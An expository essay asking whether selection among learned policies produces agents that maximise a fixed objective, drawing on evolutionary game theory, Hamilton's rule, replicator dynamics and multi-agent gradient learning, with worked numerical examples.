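# Does selection over learned policies produce agents that maximise a fixed objective?

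## What would it mean for selection to produce an optimiser?

Biologists and economists have long asked whether natural selection produces individuals that behave as if they were trying to maximise something, and if so, what. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because developers train many versions of a system, keep and copy the ones that perform well, and drop the rest. Buyers then choose among the released systems. If such selection reliably produces agents that maximise one fixed quantity, anyone who knows that quantity can predict a good deal about the agents. Otherwise, such predictions may fail even for someone who knows exactly what the selection process rewarded.

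A *policy* is a rule, learned or inherited, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Selection* is any process that makes some policies more common or more influential because of how they behave, such as breeding, imitation, neural network training or competition between products. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It considers a *lineage*, a population of copies of one agent in which only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce, and judges a policy by the long-run growth of the lineage that follows it. The paper shows that the policy with the fastest growth need not be the best one for a single copy.

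A *payoff* is what a policy gains or loses in one interaction, in units that affect its copying. *Fitness* is the expected number of copies that a policy leaves per round of selection. If fitness were the actual number of copies, the claim that the fittest policies spread would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, whether Darwin's explanation by survival of the fittest succeeds depends on what fitness means.

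### Fixed scores, and scores that depend on company

Suppose three policies, Low, Middle and High, have fixed scores of 1, 2 and 3, and each carrier of a policy leaves as many copies per round as the policy scores. Payoff and fitness are then the same number. If the policies start with equal shares, their shares after one round are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. High has 75 per cent of the population after three rounds and about 98 per cent after ten. The average score rises every round, from 2 towards 3. Once High has taken over, it is *uninvadable*, meaning no rare alternative can displace it while everyone else uses it. In this example, the surviving policy maximises the score.

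A similar result holds well beyond the toy case. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) considers organisms whose number of offspring depends only on their own traits. If all of them behave as if they were maximising that number, no mutant can invade. This roughly covers spider webs, immune systems and predator evasion, because the analysis treats the behaviour of other species as constant. But Lehmann and Rousset do not claim that selection must reach the maximum, since the way genes combine in offspring can prevent it.

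Suppose instead that the agents in the example meet in random pairs, and that High scores 3 against Low or Middle but 0 against another High. Low and Middle still score 1 and 2 whoever they meet. If x is the share of High in the population, High's fitness is 3(1 − x) and Middle's is 2, so High spreads when it makes up less than a third of the population and shrinks when it makes up more. Low dies out, and the population settles at one third High and two thirds Middle, where both score 2. Biologists call it *frequency dependence* when a policy's fitness changes with how common it and its rivals are.

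The earlier answer no longer applies. The two surviving policies score the same at the resting point, and High's score depends on how common it is, falling from 3 when it is very rare to 2 at the resting point and 0 when every agent plays it. Each of the three policies can be invaded. High can invade a population of Middle, and both of the other policies can invade a population of High. The average score is also below its peak of about 2.08, which would occur if only one agent in six played High.

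Game theory can describe what the survivors might still be maximising. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can better achieve its own objective by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two players care only about their own payoffs, have the same three actions and may randomise. If one plays High with probability 1/3 and Middle otherwise, the other earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 from High, 2 from Middle and 1 from Low. When both use this mixture, neither can do better by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. The probabilities equal the shares at which selection settled. A policy that randomises with these probabilities is also uninvadable, because a rare alternative does no better against the residents than they do against each other, and does worse against its own copies than a resident would.

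So frequency dependence does not by itself rule out a fixed objective, because the best action changes with the population while the payoff table stays the same. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, calls this conditional or best-response maximisation, in which each organism at a Nash equilibrium does the best it can given what its opponents do. Average fitness is rarely at a maximum at such an equilibrium and is sometimes at a minimum.

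But own payoff is only a candidate objective, and it fails if the pairing changes. If every agent meets a copy of itself, a policy that plays High with probability q, and Middle otherwise, earns 2 + q − 3q² on average. This is largest at q = 1/6, so selection favours a policy that plays High one time in six. A player who cared only about its own payoff, and took its partner's behaviour as given, would switch to always playing High, because against such a partner High earns 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 and Middle earns only 2. The payoffs are the same as before, and only *relatedness* has changed. Relatedness (r) is how much more likely a policy's carrier is than a non-carrier to meet a partner with the same policy. It is 0 under random matching and 1 when agents always meet copies.

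### Three claims that sound alike

"Selection produces optimisers" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about process, that selection itself maximises something, such as the population's average fitness. It can be a claim about behaviour, that the surviving policy acts as if it were maximising something. Or it can be a claim about mechanism, that the surviving policy contains a goal and searches for ways to reach it.

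With fixed scores, the process claim and the behaviour claim are both true, which helps explain why people confuse them. With interaction and random pairing, only the behaviour claim is true, because the average score ends below its peak while the survivors still play best responses. The mechanism claim remains open in both cases, because High could be a network that plans or a single line of code that always gives the same output, and the arithmetic of copying would be the same.

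The philosopher Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, distinguishes claims about the average fitness of a population from claims about the behaviour of individual organisms. Within each, he distinguishes what holds at equilibrium from the direction in which selection pushes a population that has not reached one. This makes four principles, and he argues that none of them entails any other. Sickle-cell anaemia shows that average fitness can be at a maximum when the fitness of many individuals is not. One copy of the gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease. In the standard model, the population settles where any change in gene frequencies would lower average fitness, yet it still contains people with the disease and people with no protection. Claims about equilibrium also don't entail claims about change, because selection could be poor at bringing populations to equilibrium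 even if every equilibrium were an optimum.

The gap between behaviour and mechanism is larger still, because an agent can be an *as-if maximiser* with respect to a trait it does not control. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, open with Richard Dawkins's 1982 remark that individuals do not consciously strive for anything but "behave as if maximizing something". In one of their examples, two individuals repeatedly invest in each other. Each invests a fixed starting amount plus some multiple of what the partner invested last time, and that multiple is set at birth, not chosen. Under *weak selection*, where differences in payoff change fitness only slightly, the uninvadable multiple is still exactly the one that a player with the right objective would have chosen. Lehmann and colleagues extend this reasoning to memory size, learning speed and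 the internal reward systems involved in decision making.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) sets a stricter standard for the mechanism claim. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in very well but is not an optimiser, because the human who designed it did the searching. A trained network that meets the standard is called a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser. Whether training produces such networks is a question for experiments on networks.

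The distinction matters outside the conditions in which selection shaped the policy. A policy that merely behaves as if it had an objective may stop doing so there, just as a bottle cap is no use on a bottle it doesn't fit. A policy that contains the objective and a search might instead find new ways to achieve it. Even exact evidence for the behaviour claim does not show which kind of policy selection has produced.

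An inner goal, if there is one, also need not resemble the criterion of selection. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that a single ultimate objective such as reproductive fitness can account for all intelligence, and suggests that the ability to synthesise new objectives may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence. He finds it reasonable to say that all biological intelligence arose from natural selection, but thinks this does little in practice to help work out the principles behind intelligent behaviour. This is an argument about explanation, and he offers no theorem for it. Still, people are the obvious example of agents that arose through long selection and pursue many things besides having descendants.

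### The danger of an empty answer

Any behaviour maximises some function. For any policy, we can define a function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The policy maximises that function, so knowing that a policy maximises some function gives us no information about the policy.

People who try to measure goals in AI systems face this difficulty too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats an agent as goal-directed if maximising some objective function approximates its behaviour well, and points to formal measures of goal-directedness, all relative to a stated candidate objective or class of objectives. It also requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous before a single number can represent how well the agent is doing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness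 objectively, and that ascribing a goal only reports how well a formal model fits a system. The two works disagree less than they seem to, because both make the ascription depend on a candidate. The important questions are then where the candidate comes from and whether it could turn out to be wrong.

In the theory of selection, the empty answer takes a more tempting form, which is to treat fitness itself as the goal. In the example with random pairs, selection favours whichever policy has the higher value for every x, if High is worth 3(1 − x) and Middle is worth 2. Those values are the fitnesses, so the supposed goal changes whenever the population does, and the claim means only that the policies which are spreading are spreading. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, rule out such answers. They argue that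 the link between selection and a goal would be trivial if the goal could change with gene frequencies, so the goal must stay fixed and may contain only the payoffs and r. They add that r must also stay constant while the population evolves, because a change in r would change the goal.

The restriction has a real drawback, because quantities that vary with frequency can be very useful for other purposes. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* proves that one can rewrite any symmetric game as an *additive* one, in which each party's action has the same effect whatever the other does, without changing how selection acts. The entries in the payoff table then depend on frequencies. That may be acceptable for finding which way a population is moving at a given moment, but not for finding what an agent's objective is.

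It is not quite enough for the objective to be fixed, either. Lehmann and Rousset construct, for a simple model of self-sacrifice, a function whose peak marks the end point of evolution. The function is formally correct, but they cannot match its terms to the survival or reproduction of any individual in the model, and this makes the idea of a maximising individual less attractive to them. Whether that disqualifies the function is a matter of taste. A fixed function with no natural interpretation can still be used for prediction, though it is hard to see how anyone would have guessed it in advance.

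Even then, more than one objective will always fit, as Okasha and Martens state explicitly. Doubling every payoff changes no decision. Neither does adding a constant to a player's payoff whenever its *partner* takes a particular action, since the player's own action doesn't affect whether it gets the constant. In the example with random pairs, "own payoff" and "own payoff, plus ten whenever the partner plays High" describe the survivors equally well. The two objectives would lead to different choices only if an agent had some influence over what its partner does, and no agent in these games has any.

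### The matching test

We can test a proposed objective by comparing two sets of policies. The first is the set that selection leaves in place, worked out from the payoffs and the pattern of meetings without reference to goals. The second is the set of Nash equilibria for rational players who hold the proposed objective in the same game. If the two sets coincide, the survivors behave as if they held the objective. In the example, maximising one's own payoff passed this test when partners met at random but failed when every agent met a copy of itself.

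Lehmann and colleagues and Okasha and Martens both frame the question in this way. The population that Lehmann and colleagues study lives in infinitely many patches with N adults in each, and some of the offspring migrate. They count a strategy x as uninvadable if every mutant lineage eventually dies out, and they prove that this holds exactly when

W(y, x) ≤ W(x, x) for every alternative y.

Here W(y, x) is *lineage fitness*, the average fitness of a local lineage's members over the lineage's whole life, when they play y and the rest of the population plays x. They then look for a goal function whose symmetric Nash equilibria (where everyone plays the same strategy) are the uninvadable strategies.

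They explain that W is not the function they want, because lineage fitness covers many generations and compares only two strategies, whereas an individual's goal has to rank the situations of a single generation, in which neighbours may behave in many different ways. They describe W as what a gene would maximise if genes were players, which leaves open what the individual carrying the gene would maximise.

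Okasha and Martens use a simpler model, an infinite population of two types that meet in pairs. They compare the Nash equilibria with the whole course of evolution: which type takes over, whether a mixture of the two persists, and whether it is stable. In one respect, this is a stricter test than comparing the equilibria with uninvadable strategies. A population will not leave an uninvadable strategy once it is there, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that their definition does not require populations to move towards it from elsewhere. A match with uninvadable strategies therefore shows only where selection could stop. Whether a population would ever get there depends on the dynamics and, in a game with several equilibria, may depend on where the population began.

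Both versions yield a separate answer for each class of game. Paternotte (2020) therefore calls Okasha and Martens's approach local, and contrasts it with a rival that derives the maximised quantity from Hamilton's rule, the general condition under which a gene for helping others spreads. Okasha and Martens hold that the general form of that rule doesn't imply any principle about what individuals maximise, and that the quantity, if there is one, has to be derived from the dynamics of each case.

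## Does selection among interacting policies maximise anything itself?

The matching test applies to the policies that survive. We can also ask whether selection itself maximises something, meaning that some quantity keeps rising until selection stops. Average fitness is the obvious candidate, and it rose in the example with fixed scores. To find out when it rises among interacting policies, we need an equation for how selection changes their shares.

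### The replicator equation

Suppose the carriers of several policies meet in random pairs in a very large population, and write aᵢⱼ for the payoff that policy i earns against policy j. If xⱼ is the share of policy j, policy i earns fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ on average, and the population as a whole earns f̄ = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ. Let the number of carriers of each policy grow at a rate equal to its payoff, so that a negative payoff means shrinking numbers. Each share then changes at the rate

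dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the *replicator equation*. A policy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less, however high its absolute payoff is. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) credits the equation to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and its name to Schuster and Sigmund (1983). According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the same equation results without literal reproduction when individuals imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the gain they expect.

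The equation is an idealisation. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) derives it as the limit for an infinite population, in which luck averages out. The equation also contains no mutation, so a policy with a share of zero stays at zero.

Average payoff can change for two reasons, because the shares change and because each policy's payoff changes along with the company it keeps:

df̄/dt = Σᵢ (dxᵢ/dt)fᵢ + Σᵢ xᵢ(dfᵢ/dt).

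Substituting the replicator equation into the first sum gives Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄², the variance in payoff across the population, which is never negative. The second sum can have either sign. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) separates the two sums this way and notes that the second is zero only in special cases, such as constant fitness.

Another special case is a symmetric payoff table, where aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, so both partners always earn the same amount from a meeting. We can then replace aᵢⱼ with aⱼᵢ in the second sum, ΣᵢΣⱼ xᵢaᵢⱼ(dxⱼ/dt), and add over i first, which gives Σⱼ fⱼ(dxⱼ/dt), the same as the first sum. So average payoff rises at twice the variance in payoff, and stops rising only when all the policies present earn the same. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) calls these partnership games and adds that average fitness in them rises at the maximal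 rate.

Even then, selection may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest one. Suppose there are two policies, Left and Right. When two Lefts meet, they earn 2 each, when two Rights meet, they earn 1 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If x is the share of Left, Left earns 2x on average and Right earns 1 − x, so Left spreads only if it starts above one third. A population that starts with 30 per cent Left ends up all Right, with an average payoff of 1, although an average of 2 was possible. The average rises throughout, but to reach 2 it would first have had to fall, and selection cannot lower it here.

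### Fisher's theorem and Moran's counterexample

In 1930, long before biologists had the replicator equation, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that the rate of increase in average fitness equals a variance in fitness. Many readers took it to mean that selection always raises average fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* reports a narrower reading by Price, Ewens and Edwards, in which Fisher meant that the variance equals only part of the change in average fitness. On this reading, the theorem concerns the first of the two sums above, and average fitness can fall without contradicting it.

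The broader reading holds for a single gene if each pair of gene versions has a fixed fitness and organisms mate at random. The competing "policies" are the versions of the gene. An organism that inherits one version from its mother and another from its father has the same fitness as one that inherits them the other way round, so the table of fitnesses is symmetric. This symmetry is why average fitness reaches a peak in the standard model of sickle-cell anaemia.

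The result fails with several genes. Lehmann and colleagues credit Moran, in 1964, and later Ewens with showing that selection need not raise average fitness even when organisms do not interact. Average fitness can fall because reproduction reshuffles genes. Suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, with versions A or a and B or b. Organisms with AB or ab all survive, and those with Ab or aB all die. If half of the newborns are AB and half are ab, all survive. When they mate at random, half of the pairs are mixed, and if the two genes pass on independently, half of the offspring of mixed pairs are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore dies, and average survival falls from 1 to 0.75, though the fitness of each type has not changed.

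How much this matters depends on how strong selection is. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) studies organisms with one copy of each gene under weak selection. Earlier work had shown that in this case it is enough to track how common each version of each gene is, without tracking the combinations. The genes then behave like players in a game who all receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Mehta and colleagues prove that, with two genes, selection settles on a single combination from almost every starting point, provided no two entries in the same row or column of the fitness table are equal. Changing one gene alone would not improve that combination, but it is not necessarily the fittest one.

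Policies that are copied whole are not reshuffled, so Moran's problem does not arise for them. But they can interact, which is a different problem.

### A falling average and an endless loop

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not helping, whatever the partner does, yet both would be better off if both helped. Suppose that helping costs the helper 2 and gives the partner 5, and let p be the share of helpers. Under random matching everyone receives 5p from partners on average, and helpers also pay 2, so the population's average payoff is 5p − 2p = 3p. The replicator equation becomes

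dp/dt = −2p(1 − p).

The share of helpers falls towards 0 from any starting point below 1, and average payoff falls with it. If 90 per cent of the population help at first, average payoff is 2.7 at the start, about 1.65 after one unit of time, 0.42 after two and 0.07 after three. (High enough relatedness would reverse this, because helpers would then receive more of the help.)

The spread of the policy with the higher payoff raises the average payoff by the variance in payoff, 4p(1 − p). But everyone's payoff drops as helpers disappear, which contributes −10p(1 − p). The net change in the average is −6p(1 − p).

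However, selection in this game does increase the average payoff in an adjusted version of the payoff table. As the *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* notes, adding a constant to a column of the table leaves the replicator equation unchanged. A column lists what each policy earns against one kind of partner, so adding the same amount to every entry gives no policy an advantage. The 5 that comes from a helpful partner is such a constant. Without it, helpers score −2 and the others score 0, whoever they meet. The shares change exactly as before, but the average payoff is now −2p, which rises to its maximum of 0 as helpers disappear. The same changes in shares lower the average payoff in the original table and raise it in the adjusted one, so selection does not, in general, maximise average payoff.

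When only two policies are present, some choice of constants makes the table symmetric, and selection then increases the average payoff of the adjusted table. In the earlier example with random pairs, once Low has died out, this average can be written as −2x² − (1 − x)², where x is the share of High. It peaks at one third High, which is where selection settled, while the unadjusted average score peaked at one sixth.

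With three policies, there may be no such function. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss cost 1 and a tie pay nothing, and write R, P and S for the shares of the three policies. The replicator equation gives

dR/dt = R(S − P), dP/dt = P(R − S), dS/dt = S(P − R).

The proportional growth rates of rock, paper and scissors are S − P, R − S and P − R, which add up to zero. Their sum is also the proportional growth rate of the product R × P × S, so the product never changes. If all three policies are present and their shares are not exactly equal, the population follows a closed loop. Starting from 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, it passes through 20 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 30 per cent scissors, then 30 per cent rock, 20 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, and then returns to its starting shares.

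No function of the shares can always rise, whatever constants we add to the table, because the population ends the loop in the same state it started in, and the function must therefore return to its starting value. Average payoff is 0 throughout the loop, because every win is someone else's loss. In other games that cycle, average payoff can vary. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) finds that average fitness may rise and fall along a limit cycle while its average over time stays constant.

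A small change in the payoffs can break the exact loop without making the population settle. If a win scores 2 and a loss still scores −1, the product R × P × S rises and the population spirals in to equal shares, so in this case selection does climb a function. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. It becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and each phase lasts longer than the one before.

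### Learners that go round in circles

The same thing can happen in the training of neural networks, without any copying. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in the direction that most quickly reduces a *loss*, which measures how badly the network is doing. With one network and a fixed loss, small enough steps bring the loss down. But some systems train several networks at once, and each network's loss depends on what the others do.

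*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example. One learner controls a number x and tries to minimise xy, and the other controls y and tries to minimise −xy. The first learner's gradient is y and the second's is −x, so if both descend in very small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. Then x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the pair circles the Nash equilibrium at (0, 0) without getting any closer to it. Starting from (1, 0), each loss swings between −½ and ½ for ever, although each learner always moves in the direction that lowers its own loss.

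Steps of finite size move the learners further from the equilibrium. If both learners take steps of 0.1 times their gradients, x² + y² grows by one per cent per step, and their distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 140 steps.

In some games, simultaneous learning does descend a single function. Monderer and Shapley introduced *potential games* in 1996. In its simplest form, the definition requires one function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own loss whenever that player alone changes its strategy. If all the players do gradient descent on their own losses at the same time, together they do gradient descent on the potential. The prisoner's dilemma above is a potential game, since a player who starts to help always loses 2, whatever the partner does. Written for payoffs instead of losses, the potential is −2 times the number of helpers, whereas the players'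 total payoff is 3 times the number of helpers. Players who follow their own interests therefore stop helping, which raises the potential but lowers their total payoff.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) separates the two kinds of behaviour using a square matrix that records how a small change in each parameter alters the gradient for every other. If the effect of y on the gradient for x always equals the effect of x on the gradient for y, the matrix is symmetric and the game has a potential. If the two effects are always equal in size and opposite in sign, the matrix is antisymmetric and the learners' movement conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. In the example, raising y by one unit raises the first learner's gradient by one, and raising x by one unit lowers the second learner's gradient by one, so the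 matrix is antisymmetric.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one, and most games have both parts. Suppose each learner in the example also pays a small penalty for large numbers, so that the losses are xy + 0.05x² and −xy + 0.05y². The pair now spirals inwards, halving its distance from the equilibrium in slightly more than one turn. Whether a game is competitive does not determine which part dominates. Balduzzi and colleagues give a game in which one player's loss is x² + y² and the other's is −(x² + y²). The players' interests are completely opposed, but the game has a potential because neither player's choice affects the other's gradient.

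The split applies only to the matrix at each point. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that a game's gradients are not, in general, the sum of the gradients of a potential game and those of a purely rotating one. Games with finitely many strategies do split in a similar way, into a potential part and a "harmonic" part in which the players' interests conflict completely.

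A payoff table for the replicator equation also has a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* shows that average fitness depends only on the symmetric part. Rock-paper-scissors has no symmetric part, so its average fitness never changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the symmetric part favours helpers by 1.5 and the antisymmetric part favours non-helpers by 3.5, so non-helpers win by 2 even though average fitness reflects only the part that favours helpers. A population with two policies cannot cycle, so the antisymmetric part pushes it in one direction.

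One consequence for machine learning is that there may be no number that measures progress. Letcher and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and the two losses are not a useful guide to how good the images are. They can remove much of the rotation by adding a correction to each learner's step. In the example with xy, this correction points straight at the equilibrium. When they tested it on adversarial networks that had to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely and the corrected version converged quickly. Plain gradient descent does not include the correction, so a designer has to add it. It also matters who learns with whom. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that selfish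 learners did poorly in fixed pairs but could reach the best average payoff when partners kept changing.

### Ranking policies when none of them wins

Even if selection cycles among policies, it still seems reasonable to ask which ones do well. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) rank policies by the long-run share of time that an evolving population spends using each one. They applied the method to agents including versions of the Go program AlphaGo.

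In the simplest version, a finite population starts with everyone using the same policy. Very rarely, one individual switches to a random alternative. Individuals then compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the better performer, and a parameter α sets how strongly they favour it. Because switches are rare, the new policy has either taken over or died out before the next one. The population therefore jumps from one uniform state to another, and the probability of each jump depends on how the two policies perform against each other. These probabilities determine the long-run fraction of time the population spends using each policy, which is that policy's score.

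Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in a population of 50 with α = 0.1. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their formula gives a single paper player about an 18 per cent chance of taking over a population of rock, compared with 2 per cent for a policy with no advantage. A single scissors player's chance against rock is about one in 100,000. The population keeps moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending exactly a third of its time on each.

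A policy's score depends on which rivals it faces, so a high score does not mean that the policy has more of some quality that selection rewards. If rock and scissors were the only policies available, the population would spend nearly all its time on rock. Adding paper cuts rock's score to a third, though rock itself has not changed. The ranking usefully summarises what selection does with a given set of rivals, but it is not a fixed objective.

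Replacing these equations with others of the same kind would not guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) consider every rule that moves players continuously from one combination of strategies to the next without randomness or memory of earlier play. They prove that, for a certain game with two players and three strategies each, no such rule has the Nash equilibria as its only long-run behaviour.

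This is because the Nash equilibria of this game form a closed ring, while the space of all strategies has no hole in it. A continuous rule cannot draw the whole space onto the ring, just as a rubber disc cannot be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Any such rule must therefore leave some starting points away from the ring or sometimes move players off an equilibrium. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the result also holds for approximate equilibria, in which players may fall short of their best reply by up to about 0.09.

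The theorem's scope is limited. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) stress in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the game is degenerate and depends on numerical coincidences, and that the standard of convergence is demanding. The rule "go straight to one chosen equilibrium" reaches a Nash equilibrium from anywhere, even in this game, and fails the standard only because it moves play away from the other equilibria on the ring. Milionis and colleagues show that a rule of this kind meets the full standard in games without such coincidences, and note that random processes can converge to approximate equilibria.

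But going straight to an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can find one in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule always reached an equilibrium and was easy to compute at each step, such a method would exist. The replicator equation is very easy to compute at each step because it uses only current shares and payoffs. If the conjecture is right, this kind of selection fails to reach equilibrium in some games because it is so easy to compute, and no equally easy rule would do better in all of them.

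A theorem by Charles Conley, which Milionis and colleagues use in their proof, shows that any such rule has a function that falls steadily everywhere except among states to which the system can return, if we allow arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Selection therefore increases the negative of this function everywhere except among those states. But in a game that cycles, the system may be able to return to every state in this sense. Omidshafiei and colleagues report that this happens under the replicator equation in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Conley's function is then constant, so it gives no information about where selection is heading.

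### Best replies without a climb

Selection can produce a policy that is a best reply even when the process does not maximise any quantity. Suppose selection returns a population to the same resting state after any small disturbance. All the policies present must earn the same, or their shares would be changing. If a few carriers of an absent policy were added and earned more than the residents, their share would grow under the replicator equation and the population would move away from its resting state. So no policy can earn more against this population than the residents do, and each resident policy is therefore a best reply to it.

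Mehta and colleagues prove a version of this for their games between genes. For gradient training, Balduzzi and colleagues show that a resting point that is stable by their definition is a local Nash equilibrium, where no learner can improve its own loss by slightly changing its own parameters.

The argument involves no quantity that rises over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection drives average payoff to its lowest possible value, yet not helping is the best reply once nobody helps, because a lone helper would earn −2. This is possible because a rare newcomer meets almost only residents, whose behaviour is settled. Each possible newcomer therefore has a fixed score, as the policies did in the first example, and none scores higher than the residents. Lehmann and colleagues similarly hold that fitness maximisation reveals little about behaviour while gene frequencies are still changing,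 but can describe the states that no mutant can invade.

The converse does not hold, because selection may never reach a state that is a best reply to itself. A mixture of one third Left and two thirds Right is a Nash equilibrium in the game above, but the slightest change in the shares sends the population to all Left or all Right. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is equal shares, and a population that starts with all three policies in unequal shares circles this equilibrium without reaching it.

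The argument also depends on random matching, because a policy that often meets copies of itself can survive even if it is not a best reply in terms of its own payoff.

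## What does the selected policy maximise when effects add up?

When helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 5, helpers die out under random matching but take over if they meet one another often enough. Even then, each agent would get a higher payoff by not helping, whatever its partner did, so the survivors can't be maximising their own payoffs. What they do maximise is easiest to identify when payoffs are additive, meaning that helping always lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b.

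### Relatedness without relatives

In this game, relatedness (r) is the chance that a helper's partner also helps, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner helps. It is 0 when agents are matched at random, 1 when they meet only copies of themselves, and between the two in many other cases. Suppose that each AI agent runs either a policy that helps or one that does not, and meets a copy of itself half the time and a random member of the population otherwise. When 10 per cent of the population help, a helper's partner helps with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a non-helper's partner helps with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So r is 0.5, and it would be the same for any other share of helpers. Relatedness can also be negative, down to −1, if helpers are less likely than non-helpers to meet a helper.

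This definition of r does not depend on ancestry. Okasha and Martens recall that biologists at first often defined r as the probability that two individuals carry the same gene from a common ancestor, which is one half for full siblings. They prefer the statistical definition because it makes the results more general. *The inclusive fitness controversy* likewise treats r as a population statistic, which can be positive for reasons other than ordinary kinship. Two networks trained separately by different companies could therefore count as related with respect to helping, if networks that help tend to interact with each other.

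### Hamilton's rule

Write h for the chance that a helper's partner helps and n for the chance that a non-helper's partner does. A helper earns bh − c on average and a non-helper earns bn. The gap between them is b(h − n) − c, which is rb − c. If p is the share of helpers, the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = (rb − c)p(1 − p).

Helping therefore spreads if and only if rb > c, a condition called *Hamilton's rule* after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Okasha and Martens derive the same condition for generations that don't overlap. In their derivation, the change in p is (rb − c) times the variance p(1 − p), divided by average fitness.

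With b = 5, c = 2 and r = 0.5, rb − c is 0.5 and helping takes over. When 10 per cent of the population help, helpers earn 0.75 on average and the others earn 0.25. When 90 per cent help, the figures are 2.75 and 2.25. Everyone's payoff rises as helping spreads, but the gap stays at 0.5, so selection always favours helping. Helpers go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in about nine units of time. If r were below 0.4, they would disappear from any starting share below 100 per cent.

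*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) illustrates the rule with an example in which, under the model, nobody would die to save one other person, but anyone would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. The rule also applies to harmful actions. Suppose an action raises the actor's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3, so that c = −1 and b = −3. With r = 0.2, rb − c is 0.4 and the action spreads, even though each agent that takes it lowers the population's total payoff by 2.

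*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on robots with evolving genomes. Costs and benefits added up between robots, but selection was not weak, single genes affected several traits, and genes interacted within each genome. The original rule still correctly predicted when altruism would evolve. This is good evidence about the direction of selection, but it doesn't by itself show what objective, if any, describes the resulting robots.

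### An objective that passes the matching test

A player who cares only about its own payoff never helps in this game, so own payoff fails the matching test whenever r exceeds 0.4. Okasha and Martens next try the *inclusive fitness payoff*, which is a player's own payoff plus r times its partner's. When both help, for example, each earns 3, so the inclusive fitness payoff is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. A player who does not help a helpful partner earns 5 while the partner loses 2, which gives 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. The full table for r = 0.5 is:

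| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| **Do not help** | 4 | 0 |

Helping is better by 0.5 in both columns, so a rational player with this objective helps whatever its partner does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to help, and selection leads to the same behaviour.

The match does not depend on these numbers, because the two rows of the table always differ by rb − c in each column, which is also the gap between the average payoffs of helpers and non-helpers. If rb is less than c, the only equilibrium is for nobody to help, and helping dies out. If rb equals c, every pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and selection doesn't change the shares of helpers and non-helpers.

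Similarly, when agents can choose how much to help, Lehmann and Rousset show that if giving an amount z lowers the giver's payoff by c(z) and raises the partner's by b(z), the objective is rb(z) − c(z). For example, if c(z) = z² and b(z) = 4z, the objective is 4rz − z², which peaks at z = 2r. An agent with r = 0 should then give nothing, one with r = 0.5 should give one unit, and one with r = 1 should give two. At r = 1, whatever an agent gives goes to a copy of itself, so the amount that maximises its objective also maximises the population's average payoff.

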